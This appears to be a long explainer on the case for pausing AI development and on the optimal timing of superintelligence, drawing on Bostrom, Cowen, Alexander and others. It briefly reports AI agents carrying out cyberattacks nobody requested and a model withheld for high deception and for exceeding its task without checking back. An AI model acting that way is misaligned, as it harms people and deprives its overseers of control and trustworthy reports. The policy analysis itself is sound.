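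A second statement, released in late 2025, concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories want governments to prohibit developing superintelligence, with no set end date, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute has collected more than 71,000 signatures for the statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% of people agreed and 5% favoured the status quo.

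In 2026 the demand spread to the AI companies. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He wants companies to spend more time on safety but is not asking them to stop training models.

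*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed on the need for a slower pace. World leaders made similar calls at the United Nations that month. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed those calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked for practical measures. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

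On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited the model's high levels of deception and its readiness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. The decision applied to one model, and OpenAI released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, the decision shows that a company facing fierce competition will sometimes act on a bad test result.

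"A pause" can mean a six-month halt to the largest training runs, a ban with no fixed end, a slower pace for everyone, or a delay by one company. Much of the disagreement about whether pausing would help is about which of these would happen.

### What extra time would buy

The main argument for pausing is that safety research could catch up while capabilities stand still. How much it would catch up depends on when the pause happens. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little by slowing down to study them. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

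In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which is mainly about the best date to launch a superintelligent system, Bostrom (2026) also expects the value of time to vary. He thinks safety research would advance fastest just after developers build a system with general human-level abilities and before they deploy it widely, because they could then test the system itself.

There is good evidence that recent models have faults worth studying, including the deception OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, but much less evidence about how fast researchers could correct those faults with another year. Amodei's estimate is an informed opinion, but his company would keep its commercial position if everybody slowed down together, which he counts as an advantage of the plan.

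Pausing gives safety researchers more time before dangerous systems arrive. The swapping test shows that this benefit has no counterpart on the other side, because the swapped claim, "carrying on gives them more time", is false. Opponents of a pause argue instead that carrying on gives researchers better models to study sooner. That argument was stronger in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the available models. The two considerations may balance at some point, since their strengths change in opposite directions over time, but nobody has a reason to think they balance today.

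A pause that comes too early may also achieve nothing. That makes pausing less attractive but not harmful, and people often blur the difference when they list reasons on each side. An early pause would be harmful only if it had some further effect. Bostrom suggests that people might conclude it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when pausing would have helped.

Time could also help governments and the public prepare. Governments did act in the six months after the 2023 letter, but the laboratories were still training models, so this activity is little evidence of what a pause would have added. More than three years later, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* still wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow AI development, so time alone evidently did not produce them. Again, a different mechanism could have the opposite effect, since governments might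 prepare seriously only once they face powerful systems.

### How a pause could backfire

**Accumulated hardware** is probably the best-known objection to a pause. If a pause stops large training runs but lets companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms, unused capacity builds up, which people in the field call an overhang. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year. After a two-year pause, developers could jump straight to a run nine times as large as the last one, instead of tripling the size once a year. After a six-month pause, the next run could be about 1.7 times as large.

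On these assumptions, the larger system arrives no earlier than it would have without the pause. The harm comes from the sudden advance when the pause ends. Bostrom expects abrupt advances to be riskier than steady ones, and society would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. The objection therefore applies much more to a pause in training alone than to one that also restricts chips. The growth of computing power is well documented, but nobody has seen a long pause in frontier AI end, so the claim about sudden advances remains a forecast. The claim fails the swapping test too, because continuing development does not build up a stock of chips that developers are not yet allowed to use for training.

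**Less careful developers might take the lead.** The companies most likely to honour a voluntary pause are the ones most worried about safety, so a partial pause would let the others gain on them. Bostrom estimates that the leaders are only a few months ahead, which suggests that a single company could stop for only about that long before a rival caught up. American executives publicly agreed in 2026 that everyone should slow down. Their agreement makes it less likely that a less careful company would take the lead within the United States, though agreeing to this is much easier than doing it. It also does little to settle what China would do. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI, signed the employees' statement but warned that slowing down would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

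**Work might move out of sight**, into secret programmes or countries that refuse to take part. An exemption for national security could also push development into the military, with less public oversight and more attention to destructive uses. There is no direct evidence of how much frontier research would continue in secret. Amodei's first step, which would place outside evaluators inside each company with employee-like access, is meant to make any slowdown easier to verify. Anthropic has committed to this, but evaluators invited in by a company can't report on a laboratory they don't know about.

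**A false alarm might discredit the people who raised it.** Bostrom imagines that calls for a pause are ignored, no catastrophe follows, and nobody listens to further warnings. The laboratories ignored the 2023 letter, and no catastrophe followed, but three years later the chief executives of the leading companies were asking for a slowdown themselves. We can't conclude from one case that the letter did no damage, and perhaps the industry would have supported a slowdown sooner without it. But any damage was too small to prevent the later calls.

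Bostrom lists fourteen harms in all but doesn't estimate the probability of any of them. The table covers the remaining nine. Its last column gives the closest counterpart among the effects of continuing development, or the closest opposing effect of calling for a pause.

| Possible harm | Evidence so far | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rules add paperwork and leave the real risks alone | No pause to learn from; Bostrom expects sensible safety criteria to be hard to specify | Governments write hasty rules after an accident |
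| The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and sharpens rivalry between countries | Rivalry has many other causes, so the effect is hard to isolate | Rapid progress draws attention to the same thing |
| Countries cheat on a treaty or come to blows over accusations of cheating | Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say that the necessary tools don't exist | Countries come to blows over who is ahead |
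| Recession and pessimism make people fight over limited resources | No direct evidence | Rapid automation disrupts the economy, a risk that Amodei names |
| The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers | Existing models have already carried out unwanted cyberattacks | The world meets the dangers of stronger AI sooner |
| Enforcement creates a powerful apparatus of control | No direct evidence; the risk grows with the scope of the ban | Advanced AI helps a small group take power |
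| Campaigning leads to extremism and polarisation | No measurement of the campaign's effect | Alarm at unchecked progress radicalises people |
| AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers | The executives' statements of 2026 point the other way | The campaign makes funding for safety research look moderate |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | The 2025 statement has no end date, but competition works against a lasting ban | Deployment of superintelligence proves irreversible |

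Several of these counterparts are plausible, and two come fairly close to being opposites. Pausing prolongs exposure to some dangers and delays others, and either pausing or not pausing might become permanent. But even in these cases, the considerations on each side depend on different facts. How long countries could maintain a ban has no particular connection with the chance that a deployed superintelligence escapes control.

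Some effects of a pause, such as its influence on which engineers meet and which children are born, cancel out for the same reason the pedestrian's effects do, but the effects in the table do not.

### The kind of pause matters

Bostrom compares three forms of pause. In the first, the leading developer uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new enforcement agency and is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up, but it may be too short to achieve much. In the second, a government imposes a moratorium, which can last longer but carries more risk of bureaucracy and of development shifting into military work. In the third, countries agree to prohibit development. Effective verification would reduce the risk of secret or military development, but a strict worldwide ban might never end because work could not continue anywhere.

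Whether a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe can depend heavily on whether every leading developer obeys it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause binding all of them would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, while a pause that only the careful ones obey would raise it by one. If *c* is the probability that the pause binds them all, the expected reduction in risk is 2*c* − (1 − *c*), or 3*c* − 1 percentage points.

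The benefits and harms cancel only when *c* is exactly one third. If *c* is 20%, the pause increases the risk by 0.4 percentage points, which adds 32 million expected deaths among eight billion people. If *c* is 50%, it reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points and saves 40 million lives in expectation. Someone who says the arguments "roughly cancel" could believe either value of *c*.

The model also gives a reason to work on *c* directly. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow down together, not for an immediate halt. Having those means would make a later pause more likely to bind everyone. Developing them does not build up a stock of idle chips or give a careless rival the lead. It could still draw attention to AI's strategic value or lay the foundations of a control apparatus, so the sign of its effect remains uncertain, but less so than the sign of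 a pause's effect.

### Cowen's radical uncertainty

Some people think it is a mistake to examine mechanisms one by one. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), published a few days after the pause letter, the economist Tyler Cowen argues for continuing AI development. He says that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels foresaw where they would lead, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. He concludes: "Radical agnosticism is the correct response." In his view, every specific scenario is unlikely, including human extinction, and the fact that extinction is among the possibilities should not carry much weight.

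He also distrusts the process of arguing about it, because destruction is easier to describe than the ways a complicated society might hold together. People who reason about the future from a blank slate therefore become more pessimistic the longer they go on. He still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

This could be an argument for doing nothing, but Cowen adds that doing nothing is not an option. He argues that Americans have lived through an unusual period of national dominance without radical technological change, and that this period is ending whatever happens with AI. If upheaval is coming anyway, people may as well get something in return. AI could bring great benefits, help with other existential risks, and prolong American leadership. Waiting might leave the alignment problem to China, and he sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation. He concludes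 that "we should take the plunge."

In response, Scott Alexander called the first half of this argument the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". His Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes it as moving from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, the situation would be radically uncertain, and nobody would find that reassuring.

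Alexander considers three possible improvements to the argument. The first is that things rarely kill all of humanity, so the starting estimate should be low. But the estimate depends on the comparison. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everybody, while on Alexander's telling about a dozen human species produced a more intelligent successor and were wiped out by it every time. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities and so has a 1% chance. By that reasoning, anybody could lower the estimated danger from the aliens by thinking of another hundred things they might want. This is the bookshelf problem again, since the answer changes with how one divides up the possibilities. The third is that a danger without proof counts as zero, a rule that Alexander blames for early complacency about whether the coronavirus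 could spread between people.

These replies work against the claim that uncertainty makes extinction unlikely, but Alexander's own alternative is weaker. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "are bloxors greeblic?", should give it a probability of 50%. But a person who knew nothing about AI could apply that rule to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little", and the three probabilities would add up to 150%. Alexander does not need the rule. He reached his own estimate of the risk, 33%, by thinking about the question, and he mainly demands that Cowen do the same and give a number.

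He also does not challenge Cowen's other claims. Cowen is right that a pause is not a safe default, and Bostrom makes a similar point when he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette. There is a respectable argument that if the long-run effects of pausing and of carrying on were equally unknowable and mirrored each other, they would cancel, and nearer effects such as American leadership could decide the matter. Cowen accepts that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly.

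He does not apply radical agnosticism consistently. He appeals to AI's help against other existential risks and to the consequences of China developing advanced AI first, and both are long-run effects. If radical agnosticism rules out detailed stories about extinction, it should rule these out too. If it allows them, we also have to weigh the mechanisms by which a pause might prevent a catastrophe. His premise about international cooperation is also weaker than it was. Cooperation may still fail, but by late 2026 world leaders and the heads of the main American AI laboratories were at least calling for it.

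### Six thousand more signatures

Suppose someone has weighed all this and still can't say whether a pause would help. DiGiovanni offers a test of what that indecision amounts to. Among many other considerations, the person gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed the 2023 letter. The test is whether the person should favour a pause if the number of signatories later reaches 40,000.

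Whether to pause depends on whether the earlier considerations cancelled or the person was suspending judgment. The benchmark's payoffs are again 100 if a pause helps, which has probability *p*, and −100 if it doesn't. If *p* is exactly 0.5, a bonus of 1, like the dataset, is enough to favor a pause. If *p* ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value ranges from −20 to +20 without the bonus and from −19 to +21 with it, so the bonus doesn't settle the question.

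Signatures are evidence, so they change the probability *p*, not the payoff. If *p* is exactly 0.5, signatures that raise it by half a percentage point are equivalent to a bonus of 1. The same evidence would shift a range of 0.4 to 0.6 to about 0.405 to 0.605, which has almost the same effect on expected value as the bonus.

DiGiovanni points out that the person with the range has not ignored the signatures, since they raised every probability in the set. It would take 21 independent pieces of evidence of this strength to lift the bottom of the range above one half, which would settle the matter. Further signatures on the same letter are hardly independent, because people decide whether to sign partly based on who has already signed.

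DiGiovanni argues that studying only the tractable parts of a question may leave it as unclear as before whether the overall effect is good or bad. In the model with *c*, researchers might establish beyond doubt that a universal pause cuts the risk by two points and a partial one raises it by one. If they know only that *c* lies between 20% and 50%, they still do not know whether to recommend a pause.

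Developments since 2023 amount to much more than 6,000 signatures. Chief scientists and chief executives who have seen unreleased models now say that development is going too fast. Their statements are substantial evidence about the danger and some evidence that the main American companies would take part in a slowdown. They provide little evidence about secret programmes or China. Whether this evidence moves someone from suspending judgment to supporting a pause depends on which of these questions made them unsure.

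### Two hidden piles

Not everyone accepts that a person can be in the state DiGiovanni describes. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for essays criticising his wider argument about unawareness, the fact that many possible consequences have not occurred to anyone. One entrant replied to the pause example that if neither the case for a pause nor the case against it seems stronger, the two must seem equally plausible.

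On this view, a person who wavers about a pause has a definite credence, but it keeps moving because each bout of thinking shifts it more than 6,000 signatures would. When the thinking has to stop, the person can reasonably act on whatever credence they have then. The entrant also notes that growth in signatures supports a pause only if it is faster than expected. Someone who had expected 50,000 by now should treat 40,000 as slight evidence against a pause.

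The entrant defends cancelling with an example in which Alice has two piles of heavy things, both out of sight, and we have to guess which is heavier. Alice is right-handed, so she may have put more in the right pile. But English speakers tend to think from left to right, so she may have put more in the left. The piles probably don't weigh exactly the same, but the entrant thinks it reasonable to say that their expected weights are equal.

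Alice now takes an object from the left pile and shows that it is a pebble. The left pile is now one pebble lighter, yet the entrant concludes that it is probably the heavier of the two. If Alice picked at random from all the objects, she was more likely to pick from the bigger pile, and that pile was probably ahead by more than one pebble. So a small piece of evidence seems to give the entrant a view where they had none before.

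A commenter objected that the pebble is much stronger evidence than Alice's right-handedness, so strong that the earlier hints no longer matter, whether or not they cancelled. A calculation supports this. Suppose that one pile is heavier because it has twice as many objects. Alice picks from the left pile with probability two thirds if it is the heavier one, and one third if not. Seeing her pick from the left moves someone who began at 0.5 to 0.67, and someone who began with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 to a range of about 0.57 to 0.75, which is entirely above one half. Both now expect the left pile to be heavier, so the example cannot show which of them was right to begin with.

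The commenter suggested a proper tie-breaker, a light wind that carries a little dust from one pile to the other. A person with a credence of exactly 0.5 should now bet on the pile that gained the dust. Many people would find that an odd reason for a firm preference, and those who do probably did not think that the earlier hints had cancelled exactly. The entrant can consistently accept the bet and call the preference very slight. DiGiovanni replied that he had meant the signatures only to illustrate what imprecise beliefs imply, not to argue for them. His argument for imprecise beliefs is that any single number would be arbitrary.

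Even if the entrant is right about Alice, the piles are an unusually favourable case for cancelling. Apart from two weak hints, swapping the labels "left" and "right" would leave the problem unchanged, so there is a good reason to start with a probability of one half for each. But swapping "pause" and "carry on" would change who holds the chips, which developers are ahead and how long researchers have to work, so that reason doesn't apply to a pause.

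## When to build superintelligence: a model that leaves speculation out

Someone who can't tell how the side effects of a pause add up can still ask when superintelligence should arrive if only a few easily described effects count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom answers this narrower question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the working paper that also contains his list of ways a pause could backfire. He names the considerations he leaves out and says that they matter, but he does not claim that they cancel.

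### Mundane and arcane considerations

Bostrom calls a consideration "mundane" if most educated people today would understand it and not find it outlandish, given the technological advances he assumes. He calls all other considerations "arcane", and his examples are anthropics (reasoning from the fact that one exists), the idea that we live in a simulation, aliens, trade between superintelligences, theology, decision theories on which a choice can matter without causing anything, digital minds with moral status, and infinite ethics.

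He considers arcane considerations relevant and important but harder to analyze, and he thinks that including them from the start would obscure some simpler points. He also notes that once they are included, a person's expected remaining lifespan may be infinite with or without superintelligence, in which case the comparison between the two breaks down, as it does in Pascal's wager.

Bostrom also leaves out future generations. His analysis is person-affecting, which means it counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal analysis would also count everyone who might exist later. In a preamble to the LessWrong version, he explains that he had planned to include an impersonal analysis but dropped it because the text was already too long, and that he might never write it. His main reason for leaving out the arcane was different: it is difficult.

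### Why a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

Worldwide, life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person alive today has 40 years left. He also supposes that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

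Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence today kills everyone. Launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version uses the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, *m*₀ and *m*₁, and the quality of life before and after, *q*₀ and *q*₁. Someone who faces a constant yearly risk *m* can expect to live 1/*m* more years. Launching is then better if (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, or equivalently if

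*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life afterwards is ten times as good, the limit rises to 99.7%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life and doesn't improve its quality, the limit falls to 33%, so the 97% depends on something close to a cure for ageing. Replying to commenters, Bostrom said he had picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily and denied that the result makes a 97% risk acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy would go up, and few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately.

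### How long to wait

The choice is not really between now and never, because safety research can lower the risk while the world waits. In Bostrom's timing model the risk starts at *p*₀ and shrinks by a constant fraction each year, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*). Meanwhile people go on dying at the rate *m*₀. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years,

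or immediately if this is negative.

The formula implies that the risk remaining at the best moment to launch is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the starting risk was. If safety research makes no progress, *r* is zero and the remaining risk is the familiar 97%. The table gives this level for several rates of progress, followed by the best delay for five starting risks.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
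|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | 69% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and 1% progress, but a commenter who recoded the model found that the formula gives 31.4.)

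If the starting risk is 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year, another year of research removes about two percentage points of risk. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and launching would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so the loss from waiting is also two points. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so it is worth waiting only eight months.

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. At 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 69%. At 90% a year, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to 1%, but that takes two years at most. The longest delays come at intermediate rates, when research is fast enough to justify waiting but slow enough to take a long time.

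Other mundane assumptions also change the answer greatly. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay drops back to zero, and if extra years are worth less to someone who already expects many, it rises to 4.4 years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

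In a more elaborate version, Bostrom puts numbers on the burst of safety research he expects once the system exists. Developers remove risk at 70% a year for about the first four months, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. If the system already exists and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the system is five years away and developers can speed up its arrival, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The system then launches 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

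### Counting future generations

Two decades earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) gave very different advice by counting everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10^13 stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster forfeits more than ten trillion possible lives.

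This is an argument against haste, although it may seem to favor it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses less than 1% of the time available, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

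With a 20% initial risk and 10% annual progress, the best time to launch under the person-affecting model is after eight months, when the risk is still almost 19%. Ten more years of research would bring it down to about 6.5%. By the 2003 reckoning, that reduction of 12 percentage points would be worth a delay of more than 120 million years, far longer than the ten years it requires.

The two papers are consistent and differ mainly in whose lives they count. *Astronomical Waste* already argued that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people will die of old age first, and so has more reason to want speed.

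Delay carries risk on the impersonal view too, because something other than AI might destroy humanity in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, models the timing decision using this trade-off and finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, though selfish actors would accept more.

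Bostrom's set-up gives a rough impersonal answer if we replace a person's yearly risk of dying with humanity's yearly risk of extinction and ignore the small loss from delay itself. Suppose that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and that a successful launch would end them. With the same 20% starting risk and 10% progress, the best delay is 29 years. If the yearly chance is 1%, the best delay is 8 years. Nobody knows the true chance, but both delays are much longer than eight months.

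### Models in which growth changes the risk

The timing models treat the danger from other technologies as fixed, but economists have also studied what happens when growth changes it. In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In that case, faster growth raises the risk at first but lowers it in the long run, because richer societies spend more on safety. Under less favourable assumptions about research and the scale of the danger, a catastrophe may be unavoidable however fast the economy grows.

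*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that if dangerous technology already exists, stopping growth is not safe, and the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. The simplest reason is that faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology. If the yearly danger depends only on that level, growing twice as fast halves the total danger.

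The answer changes if the danger comes from taking new steps. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), running the same risky experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but faster growth increases it if doubling the rate of experiments more than doubles the danger.

A stretch of progress that takes one year at today's speed takes 1/*g* years at *g* times that speed. If existing technologies pose a danger of *s* per year, they contribute *s*/*g* in total. If the yearly danger from new experiments is *k* × *g*, the experiments contribute *k* at any speed, because the higher yearly danger is exactly offset by the shorter time. If their yearly danger is *k* × *g*², they contribute *k* × *g*, and the combined danger is lowest when *g* equals √(*s*/*k*). With *s* at 0.1%, the safest speed is then twice today's if *k* is 0.025% and half of today's if *k* is 0.4%. Whether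 acceleration is good or bad thus depends on *k*, which nobody has measured.

So the effects of speed can cancel, but only under one specific assumption about how experiments cause harm. The models may also describe the wrong danger. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the 2020 model would keep the yearly risk constant, although the real risk might well fall close to zero once nobody was inventing anything dangerous. According to the forum post *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the model ties risk to consumption when new technology is the more likely source.

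The results are even harder to apply to AI. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration that affects all sectors equally, and they make an exception for cases where acceleration directly adds to the risk. A race to superintelligence affects one sector more than the others and may well be such an exception.

Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asks how long society should use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If people soon have all they want, more growth is not worth much danger. But if AI also reduces mortality, the same benefit that produces the 97%, the tolerable risk rises greatly.

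### What the critics objected to

Bostrom states his exclusions clearly, and his critics mostly object to how he uses the results. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, calls the passage restricting Bostrom's paper to existing people a "deniability clause". He expects that Bostrom could answer any charge of recklessness by saying he was only exploring one perspective, while readers take away the message that speed is good. Häggström adds that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, since a catastrophe might come before the postponed half is published.

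Häggström also argues that the model leaves out what living people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that many care about future generations. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and notes that the paper doesn't discuss consent. His point about consent doesn't depend on his view of people's preferences, which is a guess.

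On LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objected that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a sum of healthy life-years captures neither concern. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the person-affecting view overall. He sees it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence, and thinks it is reasonable to handle a complicated subject by working out one theory at a time.

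Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that the ethical assumption already determines the result, and that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on faint hopes of immortality. He also pointed out that the paper often states its claims without making them conditional on that assumption, as with the surgery analogy in its conclusion. Bostrom responded that the restriction is in the title, and that governments give little weight to people who might live in future millennia. That fairly describes most budgets, but as Habryka replied, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

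Another commenter calculated how much the restriction matters by assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the case with a 20% risk and 10% progress, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from almost 19% to about 6%. Under this assumption, the best delay was at least four years in every case he tested.

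### From setting aside to ignoring

Bostrom concludes that if only mundane effects on existing people count, long delays are best only under fairly special conditions. This conditional claim holds up well, but he says that the analysis does not on its own support any policy. Someone who wants to act on it needs a reason to think that the considerations it leaves out can be ignored.

Showing that speculative considerations wouldn't change the decision would be enough to justify leaving them out of the model. But the commenter's calculation shows that counting future generations would change it, even if they got only a modest share of the weight. A moral parliament that gave them a few seats would probably vote for a different date.

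Leaving considerations out would also be justified if they could be shown to cancel. Bostrom makes this claim only about people's concern for their relatives. Grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young might want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he thinks this could be "roughly a wash". The swapping test gives him some support, but only if affection is about equally strong in both directions. The test fails for descendants who have not been born, because they have a great deal to gain from a safer launch, while their counterparts, the ancestors who have already died, have nothing to gain from an early one.

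A third possible reason for leaving considerations out is that nobody can weigh them. This is the idea behind bracketing, and it fits many of the arcane ones. One commenter argued that if other advanced civilisations exist, releasing an uncontrolled superintelligence among them would be antisocial, so humanity should take its time. Bostrom replied that such civilisations might also care whether humanity produces a superintelligence at all, which would favour speed, but he called his views tentative. Neither had a way to compare the two effects or claimed that they were equal.

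But the same excuse doesn't apply to future generations, because Bostrom weighed them in 2003. It also doesn't apply to some of the model's other omissions. Several commenters asked about outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. One reader suggested that Bostrom had excluded these as arcane, and another replied that fates worse than death happen every day. Such outcomes require no exotic theory, and including them would lower the acceptable risk.

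A decision-maker could argue that future people don't matter morally, or that a government's duty is only to its living citizens. Either argument would justify ignoring future people, but someone would have to make it, and the paper doesn't.

In Bostrom's slogan, the advice to hurry until the system exists depends more on the exclusions than the advice to pause once it does. The advice to pause rests on a prediction about when safety research is most productive, and someone who counts future generations can accept that prediction and pause for longer. The advice to hurry rests largely on the 170,000 people who die every day. For someone who also counts the people of the next billion years, those deaths are still a terrible loss, but they justify very little extra risk of extinction.

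## Whether to publish AI research and release model weights

Bostrom's timing model takes the pace of safety research as given, but that pace depends partly on how much AI developers share with outsiders. They can share papers and code, or release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and modify the model. Openness might help outside researchers find dangerous faults, but it might also help criminals or careless competitors. A decade ago people could only speculate about most of these effects. Developers have since released some models and withheld others, so there is now evidence on several of the effects.

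### Where openness changes sign

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom found the short-run effects of openness easiest to judge. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so sharing it lets more people benefit. In the medium run, a laboratory that chooses to share more than it has to probably speeds up progress, but a law or professional norm that forces every company to share may slow it, because companies may invest less in research that rivals can copy.

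Faster progress could also spread harmful uses, and here Bostrom comes close to saying that speculative effects cancel. Autonomous weapons might set off arms races, but they might also reduce civilian casualties. Better surveillance might help oppressive governments, but might also prevent crime. He finds the favourable effects perhaps at least as plausible as the harmful ones, and concludes that faster progress is still good on balance in the short and medium term. The effects in each pair work through different mechanisms, so they fail the swapping test. His conclusion depends on the economic benefits being larger than any net harm that remains, a judgment he bases largely on past growth.

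For the long run, he considers how openness affects two problems: getting advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good. The table lists the main effects.

| Effect of more openness | Usual direction | What could change the sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress speeds up | Good for people alive now, almost 1% of whom die each year | Giving future generations equal weight, since the world has less time to prepare (though AI might also prevent other catastrophes) |
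| The race between developers gets closer | Bad, because the leader can't stop for six months to finish safety work, or run a safe system that is a hundred times slower | Sharing only in the early years, when the information would spread before the final stage anyway |
| Power is less concentrated | Good, because more people's wishes shape the future | A technology that makes attack much easier than defence, since one of many independent groups would eventually use it |
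| Outsiders join the work | Good, because they may be less biased and more public-spirited | An unusually altruistic developer, whose focus on safety outsiders would dilute |
| Everyone knows what AI can do | Good, because governments and the public can prepare | Competitors speeding up in response |

Openness could also shift power toward either established institutions or newcomers. If chips are the scarce resource, sharing algorithms favours the governments and companies that can afford the most chips. If only a single clever idea is missing, sharing everything else gives a small unknown group a better chance of finding it.

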